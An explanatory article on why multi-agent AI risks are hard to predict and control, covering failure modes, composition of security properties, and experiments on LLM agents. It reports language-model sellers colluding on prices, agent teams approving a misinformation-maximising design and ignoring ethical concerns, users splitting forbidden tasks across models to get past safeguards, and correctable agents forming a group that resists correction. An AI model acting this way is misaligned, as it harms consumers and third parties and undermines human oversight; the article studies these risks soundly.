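# Why multi-agent AI risks are harder to predict and control than single-agent risks

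## What is a multi-agent risk, and how does it differ from a single-agent risk?

A multi-agent risk is a risk of harm that comes from how AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) excludes dangers that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, however serious they are. For example, a chatbot inventing a legal precedent is a single-agent problem, but it becomes a multi-agent problem if other agents copy the precedent from one another until it looks well supported.

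An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, usually through software tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text) with software that supplies memory, tools and a way to send messages. According to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents differ from older automation because they decide what to do as they go instead of following a set plan. This makes them more flexible but often less reliable.

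An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is any group of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, even if nobody designed it. Two AI shopping assistants that bid for the same concert ticket form such a system for as long as the auction lasts, even if neither principal knows the other exists.

### Three settings

How much anyone can know or do about a multi-agent system depends heavily on who runs it.

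In the simplest case, one operator runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute give the example of a company hiring an employee. A personnel agent processes the hire, an IT agent sets up accounts, and a finance agent arranges payroll. The company configures each agent and can, in principle, read everything they send each other.

In a second setting, agents working for different users draw on the same resource. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one diner, but if every diner's assistant does it, the booking system stops working for everybody. The resource's owner still has some control, such as capping reservations on a booking site, but cannot see what each user has asked for.

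Other multi-agent systems are open networks that nobody runs, such as a market in which many firms' agents negotiate and trade. The participants may have no common communication protocol or oversight, and some may be hostile. A company can enter such a network without deciding to. Once its purchasing agent starts negotiating with a supplier's sales agent, part of the system is outside the company's control.

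### What "predict" and "control" mean

Here, predicting how a group will behave means inferring it from tests of the group's members. Hammond and colleagues observed in early 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. Developers have therefore mostly had to rely on this kind of inference.

Their own experiment shows how the inference can fail. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each specialised model would presumably have passed a test of its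 own country's rules.

The experimenters gave the two models conflicting conventions by design, so the 77.5% failure rate does not estimate how often such failures would happen on real roads. The missing knowledge was about the pairing, and anyone who knew both conventions and knew that the models would share a street could have foreseen the failures. Whether multi-agent risks are hard to predict in general depends partly on how often such knowledge is available and partly on whether it would be enough to predict the outcome.

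Control covers detecting that something has gone wrong, correcting it and, if correction fails, stopping it. With one agent and one operator, the operator can usually attempt all three. In a group of agents with different operators, one operator may not be able to do so. It may see only its own agent's half of an exchange, and switching that agent off leaves the others running.

### Failure modes and risk factors

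Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three modes, based on whether the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as when two cars try to make way for an ambulance but end up blocking it between them. Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. It covers any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse, including wars and the overfishing of a shared lake. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute, even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, typically where competition is supposed to protect them. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets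 with two competitors adoption raised profit margins by 28%. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a pricing algorithm may learn that high prices are more profitable.

Progress in AI should affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, so experiments on older models are a weak guide to how common it will be. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Making each agent faithful to its principal is not enough, because loyal agents will still come into conflict if their principals want incompatible things.

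Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors that make one or more of the failure modes more likely. They do not consider the list complete, and the factors overlap.

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others need and lack. A trading agent may learn to manipulate a financial market by exploiting what other traders cannot see.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can greatly change the behaviour of the group. A falsehood can spread as one AI system hands it to the next.
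- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices can favour undesirable behaviour. In one experiment with a population of language-model agents, cooperation failed to evolve.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour, amid heavy automated trading.
- Commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make believable promises, or may be unable to go back on rash ones. A "dead hand" that retaliates automatically for a nuclear strike deters attack, but a false alarm could trigger it too.
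- Emergent agency: a group can acquire abilities or goals that no member has. A user can get past safeguards by splitting a forbidden task among several models, each of them safe by itself.
- Multi-agent security: connections between agents open new routes for attack. A malicious input can pass from agent to agent like an infection.

The evidence behind these examples is uneven. The petrol price and Flash Crash cases happened in real markets and caused losses, but they involved pricing and trading programs much simpler than a language model. The cases with language models come largely from simulations. In one, five different models played the governments of eight countries, and all five escalated in some way even when peaceful options were open. That result is a reason to worry about using such models as military advisers, but it is not an estimate of the probability of a war.

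Many failures need no clash of interests at all. Reid and colleagues look only at teams under one operator and still find six ways for them to go wrong:

- one agent's errors spread through the network and gain strength on the way
- agents misread or lose messages, or talk in circles
- agents built on similar models make the same mistake together, a correlated failure that the authors call monoculture collapse
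- agents endorse one another's errors when they should be checking them
- an agent acts on false assumptions about what another knows or intends
- agents pursue goals that make sense one by one and add up to a poor result for the organisation

Common ownership removes many reasons for conflict between agents, but a sales agent and a credit-control agent in the same firm can still work against each other if each has its own target.

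### The two risk profiles compared

Single-agent risks carry over into every multi-agent system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. It has no separate chapter on interaction between agents, but an unreliable agent remains unreliable when it joins a team, and a criminal who can misuse one agent can misuse several. Reid and colleagues argue that interaction transforms these risks as well as accumulating them. In their account, one agent's hallucination, a confident falsehood, becomes a premise for the next agent's work, and a bias that the agents share becomes a blind spot for the whole group. They therefore warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

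A comparison therefore has to show what interaction adds to the risks already present.

| | One agent | Added when agents interact |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A flaw in the agent, a poor instruction or a malicious user | Incompatible plans, clashing goals, unwanted cooperation, or an error that other agents take up |
| What a forecaster must know | How the agent behaves in the situations it is likely to meet | Which other agents it will meet, what they know and want, how they connect and how each responds to the rest |
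| Where the evidence lies | In tests of the agent and the record of its actions | In the exchanges between agents, which may sit in the records of several organisations |
| Who can intervene | The developer or the operator | The operator, if it runs every agent; otherwise each party for its own agents, and the owner of a shared resource for access to it; in an open network, nobody for the whole |
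| Who answers for the harm | Usually the developer, the operator or the user, though the law is still developing | Unsettled where no single agent caused it |

Fewer of the problems in the right-hand column apply to a team of agents under one operator. The operator can find out which agents will interact, holds the records, has the authority to act, and will usually be the obvious party to hold responsible for damage. It is still difficult to work out how the agents will respond to one another. In an open network, every problem in the table applies. A claim about "multi-agent systems" that rests on evidence from one of these settings may not hold in another.

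The table also leaves out the benefits of multi-agent systems, which Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect. These include greater robustness and new ways to make single agents safer. A second agent can repeat the first one's mistake or catch it, so we can't judge from a list of risks alone whether the benefits outweigh them.

### How experts rank multi-agent risks

In the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks, experts rated multi-agent risks as serious but did not rank them at the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The study had 272 participants and three rounds between September and November 2025. Multi-agent risks were one of 24 categories, and 109 participants claimed expertise in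 them.

The experts did not rank multi-agent risks among the five most severe over the next five years, a group that includes dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. Multi-agent risks were also not among the five that participants most often picked as a top concern. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%, but multi-agent risks were not one of them, so the estimate for them is between 5% and 10%.

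It is unclear how much the middling rank means. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right, and thought that ordinary measures could deal with the consequences, such as better transparency if agents invent private languages and better controls on deployed systems if they coordinate cyberattacks. If multi-agent systems are mainly a catalyst, the ranking probably understates their importance, because an attack by a group of agents can be counted under cyberattacks instead. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the survey imposed distinct labels on overlapping categories.

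Other participants rejected the milder view. One worried less about a sudden leap by a single very powerful system than about many cooperating agents outpacing human oversight. Another expected people to become so dependent on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch the system off to find out what was wrong with it. These are the opinions of AI risk specialists with no proven record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

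*Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on AI reliability and security, however, scored each line of research by multiplying its importance by its tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. The two results are compatible because a risk can rank below others in expected damage and still be more worth studying, particularly when few people have studied it.

The Delphi panel gave primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that set rules for them. For multi-agent risks, another candidate is the infrastructure providers that supply computing power, data and cloud services. One participant held them highly responsible because much of the traffic between agents and their tools passes through the providers' networks, where they could require proof of identity for sensitive requests.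 Saeri and colleagues cite the responsibility of infrastructure providers for multi-agent risks as a disagreement that more data will not settle, because it depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes relative to immediate ones and on where in the supply chain liability should fall.

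## Can agents that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that secure computer systems can become insecure when combined, and the same kind of failure has since happened in real markets and in experiments with language models. How often it happens is much less clear, and some kinds of safety carry over from individual agents to the group.

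A property is compositional if connecting two systems that each have it always produces a system that has it too. Being free of lead is compositional, because lead-free parts always make a lead-free machine. Weighing less than a kilogram is not, because two 600-gram parts make a 1.2-kilogram machine.

Some safety properties of individual agents carry over to a group, and others don't. If none of a company's agents can open the payroll file, no team of those agents can open it either. But if each agent keeps its own spending below $1,000 a day, ten agents can still spend nearly $10,000 a day. You can predict that total by adding up the limits, but failures are harder to foresee when the agents respond to one another.

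### A precedent from computer security

Designers of military computers in the 1980s wanted to keep secret and unclassified material on one system without letting uncleared users learn what cleared users were doing. This kind of requirement is called an information-flow property. A strong version, noninterference, means that nothing cleared users do can affect what uncleared users see.

The computer scientist Daryl McCullough extended noninterference to systems whose behaviour is not fully determined by their inputs. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) gives a slightly simplified form of his test. If some secret inputs are added to or deleted from any run the system could produce, it must be possible to adjust the secret outputs so that the result is also a run the system could produce. The unclassified user sees the same thing in both runs, so cannot tell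 which secret inputs occurred.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each meet such a condition alone but lose it when connected. To illustrate, suppose a device takes two secret bits, *a* and *b*, and tosses a coin to get a random bit *r*. It sends *r* to users cleared to see secrets and publishes *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The published bit is as random as the coin toss, so it reveals nothing about *a*.

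We can now connect the device to a relay that returns its secret output as the secret input *b*. The relay publishes nothing, so it cannot leak anything by itself. But *b* now equals *r*, so the published bit becomes *a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r*, which is *a*. Anyone can read the secret, although both devices work exactly as before. The first device was secure only while *b* was independent of the coin toss.

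Two systems that each protect a secret can reveal it when connected. McLean (1994) showed in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that confidentiality depends on the whole set of runs a system could produce, not on any single run. An observer stays ignorant only if many different secret histories could explain what they see. Connecting two systems rules out some of those histories, since each system's inputs must now match the other's outputs, and the observer may be able to work out the secret from the histories that remain.

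How systems are connected also matters. McLean found that McCullough's generalised noninterference holds when one system only passes its output to the next, but can fail when there is feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that a weaker condition, which several practical security tools enforce, can also fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side.

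These theorems do not apply directly to language models, because nobody can write down every run a language model could produce. They do suggest looking for trouble where agents are connected by feedback, as agents that read and answer one another's messages are almost all the time.

### Pricing rules that are harmless alone

Two very simple programs can also produce harmful feedback. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his biology lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the two new copies each cost more than $1.7 million.

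Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, the rival reset its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the rival did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order.

Neither rule is dangerous against a competitor whose price stays put. The undercutting seller would settle just below that price, and the other would settle 27% above it. Together, however, they multiply both prices in every round by

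0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

After *n* rounds, a book that started at $100 costs $100 × 1.2684ⁿ. That comes to about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $1.35 million after 40 and $23.4 million after 52. At one round a day, the climb takes less than two months. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the rival's followed it down to $134.97.

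Prices spiral upwards whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. Neither seller could check this from its own rule alone, but anyone who knew both rules could have done so by multiplying the two factors. A cap in either program would have prevented the spiral. If the first seller had refused to charge more than $200, its rival would have stopped at about $254. The episode probably did little harm, since buyers could still get a cheap used copy.

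A smaller price rise can cost buyers far more, because they may not notice it. German petrol margins, for example, increased after 2017. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors found that, in markets with two stations, margins rose only when both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Margins did not rise in this way at stations with no nearby competitor. This suggests that the algorithms raised margins through their effect on competition rather than simply by setting prices more cleverly. The evidence predates language-model agents.

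Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has since put language-model agents in a similar position. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this kind of contest, which economists call Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by undercutting the others. In the textbook version, prices fall to cost.

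When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed each agent's price.

The result without a private channel is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so the test of collusion is how far prices stayed above cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report that margin or the number of games. It attributes the loss of competition partly to the agents' similarity, since agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. A market of agents from different developers might behave differently.

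Individually, these sellers do nothing unusual. A shop may look at its competitors' prices and try to make a profit. Competition is a property of the whole market, so testing one seller cannot show whether the market will be competitive.

### AI organisations compared with single agents

A team of agents can also behave worse than a single agent when all its members share a goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with an "AI organisation", a team whose members ran on the same model but had different roles. Both received the same 12 jobs, in each of which a business goal conflicted with an ethical concern.

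Ten jobs were consulting briefs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One was about how a regional bank could expand and increase its profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued that goal through discriminatory lending, which led to a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the organisation, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion between them, so that both versions considered the problem from several angles.

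The other two jobs were software projects. In one, agents built a news recommender for a collection of articles in which false stories attracted more views. In the other, they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the consulting proposals for business value and for adherence to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. For the software, the researchers counted the false articles it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Their consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7.

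Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as a perfect ethics score. Shen and colleagues therefore removed the refusals, which left a gap of 2.27 points. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, but they also scored the organisations lower, so the gap is unlikely to be just a quirk of the automated grader.

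The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when the job was divided up, an agent responsible only for financial projections or web searches tended to do that task without considering whether the plan was acceptable, while a single agent had the whole plan in view. Second, organisations in the news project used fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, less often than single agents did. Of the 50 single agents, 30 combined a language model with such safeguards, while 37 of the 50 organisations relied on a language model alone.

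The agents also failed to correct one another. In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the other agents ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that would maximise misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it, although it had written a more balanced algorithm. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may treat ethics as someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

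They repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 to find out whether a better-behaved model would solve the problem. The table gives the organisation's score minus the single agent's, with each scored from 0 to 1. A negative ethics figure means the organisation behaved less ethically.

| Job | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
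| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The gap almost disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment. In the news project, single agents and organisations both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. A better model can therefore make a group safer without making it as safe as a single agent.

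Shen and colleagues found large gaps between single agents and teams with Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 produced unethical proposals both alone and in teams, so there was little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its organisations ineffective. Neither result shows that agents that are safe alone stay safe together, because GPT-4.1 was not safe alone and GPT-5-mini barely worked as a team.

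The design of the jobs also limits the conclusion. The researchers chose problems in which less ethical solutions could bring better business results, and the organisations were better at finding profitable solutions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the organisations pursuing the stated goal more effectively. In jobs where ethical solutions also bring better business results, the same ability might do no harm.

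### Biases that appear in the group

A group can also develop a preference that nobody detects in its members. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24 and asked each to choose a letter from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds, but nobody told them they belonged to a group.

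All four models tested settled on a shared letter, three of them in about 15 rounds of the whole population. Although the rules made every letter equally good, some letters won far more often than others, and the most common winners differed between models.

To find the reason, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. On their first move, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. On the second move, they usually repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure, but the overall split was still about even.

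A bias appeared on the third move. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the probability of choosing M rose to 56.3%. From then on, agents were more likely to succeed with M, which made them more likely to choose it again, and the group drifted towards M.

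Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that tests of isolated agents do not easily reveal such biases. That is true of a test that looks only at an agent's first move. But the 84.8% and 45.1% figures describe how one agent responds to a given memory, so the source of the bias was already present in the individual agents. A thorough enough tester could have found it by trying different memories on a single agent, without running a group. The number of possible five-round memories rises from 1,024 with two letters to ten billion with ten, so running the group soon becomes the easier test.

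The strength of a convention also depended on the model. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one agent that kept using the other letter was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With the older Llama 2, such agents had to make up as much as 67% of the group to overturn a convention.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the models might just be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models recognised a coordination game but not that a whole group was playing it. When asked, every model answered that it was playing against one opponent. Sticking to the first successful letter would be a good strategy against one opponent, but in a large group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. The criticism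 somewhat weakens the claim that agreement arose spontaneously, but it does much less to explain the bias, because the rules of a coordination game give no reason to prefer M to Q.

Choosing a letter is harmless, and the models tested are now old, but the experiment matters for safety because developers often check for bias by questioning one model at a time. If agents settled on shared habits for screening job applicants, for example, those habits could be biased even if each agent's first decision showed no bias.

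### When safety does carry over

One counterexample proves that a property is not compositional, but it doesn't show how many groups lose it in practice. Most of the cases above also come from people who were looking for failures or who noticed something strange. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of agent teams and counted how many are less safe than their members, so the overall rate is unknown.

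In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the stronger claim that the safety properties of individual agents "often" fail to carry over to groups. He also cites a result that agents willing to accept correction can form a group that resists it. The incidents he discusses are serious, but he selected them because something had gone wrong, so they do not justify assuming that any given group is unsafe. They are still a good reason for testing groups separately from their members, because that requires only that failures are possible and harmful.

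After computer security researchers found that one property could be lost when systems that had it were connected, they looked for others that would survive. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) proposed restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about secret information and survives when restrictive systems are connected. McLean showed that separability, which keeps secret and unclassified activity completely independent, survives even when connected systems feed their outputs back to each other.

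Such guarantees can be stricter than necessary. Separability forbids copying unclassified activity into a secret log, even though unclassified users learn nothing from the log. Zakinthinos and Lee found a weaker property that permits the log, still blocks every flow of secret information to unclassified users, and composes. When a property fails to compose, a similar one that does compose may therefore provide the same protection.

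Hard limits on permissions are the clearest candidates for safeguards that still hold when AI agents work in a group. If software outside the model blocks every agent in a group from deleting a database, whatever messages the agents receive, the group cannot delete it either, because one of the agents would have to carry out the deletion. This argument does not depend on how clever the agents are.

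An agent that refused every harmful request in a test may still act unsafely when other agents send it messages that no tester tried. For the same reason, a rule in an agent's instructions is weaker than a block enforced from outside the agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which instructions alone could fail to prevent collusion when it was profitable, while outside enforcement reduced it.

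Even hard limits that work for a single agent work for a group only under certain conditions. The limit has to cover every agent that could perform the action. If a purchasing agent cannot send money but can ask a finance agent to do so, blocking the purchasing agent does not prevent the payment. The limit also fails if one agent can lift it by changing another's permissions. Finally, the limit must apply to an outcome that a single action can cause. Many harms don't meet this condition, because people can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless.

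When harm depends on what agents do in total, the limit has to apply to the total. Ten agents that may each spend $1,000 can together spend $10,000, unless they all draw on one account with a $1,000 limit. An operator that runs all ten can set up such an account. In an open market, the agents belong to different firms, and no single firm can impose a common limit on the others.

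## What goes wrong when each agent holds only some of the information?

A group of agents can make a choice that every member would reject if it knew what the others know. Three kinds of information gap cause this problem, and each needs a different remedy.

Agents that want the same outcome can each hold part of the information and fail to combine it. An agent may also have a reason to hide or misreport what it knows, usually because honesty would get its principal a worse deal. Or the agents may have the relevant facts while the people overseeing them do not.

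### Why scattered facts make planning harder

Suppose two robots must meet on a grid as soon as possible, but neither can see the other and their motors sometimes fail. Each robot needs a plan that gives a move for every series of positions it might observe. How well each plan works depends on what the other robot does.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The agents act on a shared world and receive one common reward, but each makes its own observations. The question is whether some set of plans, one per agent, achieves at least a given reward within a limited number of steps.

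Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, proved that this question is NEXP-complete even for two agents. This puts it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. For one agent with incomplete observations, the same question is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can answer it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. In the worst case, exact methods take exponential time for one agent and most likely doubly exponential time for two, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

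A single agent can work out the best action for each series of observations separately. With two agents, the best action also depends on what the partner will do, which depends on observations the first agent cannot see. A planner may therefore have to compare whole plans. If each agent has two possible actions and sees one of two things after each action, a five-step plan must specify an action for each of 31 situations. That gives 2³¹, or about two billion, plans for each agent and more than four quintillion pairs of plans.

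The agents in this model have no conflict of interest, so the difficulty comes entirely from their separate observations. If they could exchange messages instantly and without penalty, most of it would disappear. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that such a team can do no better than to reveal everything, and that the planning problem then becomes PSPACE-complete again. A team that reveals everything can do as well as one whose members keep quiet or lie, because each member can work out what it would have heard under the other arrangement and act on that.

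Messages between real agents take time and money, and Hammond and colleagues note that an agent may have to act before it can share everything relevant. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that letting agents exchange messages, possibly at a cost, did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied.

A worst-case result shows that some problems are extremely hard, but not how common such problems are. Goldman and Zilberstein also identified classes of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, including some in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024), Koops, Junges and Jansen gave up the guarantee of a perfect plan so they could plan over more steps, and their results were competitive with those of the best existing methods.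 *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) reports that simple learning methods came close to the best known plans in some problems where the agents affected one another only weakly.

The theorem rules out any general method that quickly finds the best joint plan for every team, however good AI becomes, but it doesn't prevent two AI agents from arranging a meeting.

### Groups that overlook what their members know

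Language-model agents often fail even to mention a fact that the others lack. Psychologists study this failure with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts only one group member knows favour the right one.

For example, suppose four agents must choose between two warehouse sites, Southfield and Northgate, and each fact in favour of a site counts as one point. All four know three facts in favour of Southfield and one in favour of Northgate. Each also knows one more fact in favour of Northgate that the others don't know. Northgate is better by five points to three when all the facts are counted, but each agent knows of only two points for Northgate, so all four start out preferring Southfield.

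| Agents that have shared their private fact | Northgate's points, as counted by an agent that has shared | Northgate's points, as counted by an agent that has not | Southfield's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | – | 3 |

If only one agent shares its information, none of them will prefer Northgate. Two must share theirs to change the other two agents' minds, and three must do so for all four to agree. If the agents begin by stating their preferences, they find that everyone favours Southfield and may see no reason to continue the discussion.

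People make this mistake too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time discussing facts every member knew than facts only one member knew, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had full information.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models on them. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups in which the facts were split among the agents. Of the automatically generated tasks, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with one agent's share. Because the tasks were designed to expose this weakness, the 30.1% doesn't show how often groups would succeed at ordinary teamwork.

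To find where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent share all its facts in its first message. On a subset of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them.

A cheaper fix worked nearly as well for GPT-4.1. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence before voting. This raised accuracy to 80% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simply asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew helped much less. Discussion also helped less in larger groups, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

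Those models date from 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic published a similar experiment with newer ones, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 rounds. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every round.

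The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models will make this failure rarer. But even the Mythos 5 groups got about 15% of the decisions wrong, although a single agent with all the information would almost always have got them right.

### When an agent gains by hiding what it knows

Asking for full disclosure does not work when agents represent different interests. Suppose one agent is selling a machine for a principal who would accept anything above $40, and another is buying it for a principal who would pay up to $60. Both principals would gain from a sale at $50. But each agent knows only its own principal's limit, so the seller can profit by asking for more than it needs and the buyer by offering less than it could.

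Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem applies when each side's valuation could lie anywhere in some range, the two ranges overlap, and neither side's valuation gives any information about the other's. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

- each side does best by reporting its true valuation, if the other does so too
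- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside the deal subsidises it
- a sale takes place whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does

The theorem requires honest reporting, but its result also applies when traders bluff. If two traders settle into a pattern of bluffing, they could instead tell a broker their true valuations and have the broker bluff for them in the same way, with the same result. The theorem therefore covers every form of haggling, as well as a central coordinator that asks both sides for their limits.

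In Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example, scaled here to dollars, both valuations are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible procedure then produces a sale only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller with a $40 limit asks for $51.67 and the buyer with a $60 limit offers $48.33, so they don't trade.

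Under this rule, 44% of the sales that would benefit both sides never happen. These are the least valuable sales, so the traders lose only about 16% of the total possible gains.

Other results limit how much of the gains from trade private information can eliminate. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. With more traders, the loss can be smaller. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a simple procedure that loses at most the least profitable trade, so a market with ten profitable trades keeps at least 90% of the gains.

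The assumptions matter too. If the seller's valuation can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that perfect bargaining is also possible in some natural cases where an object's value to a trader is not simply a sum of money.

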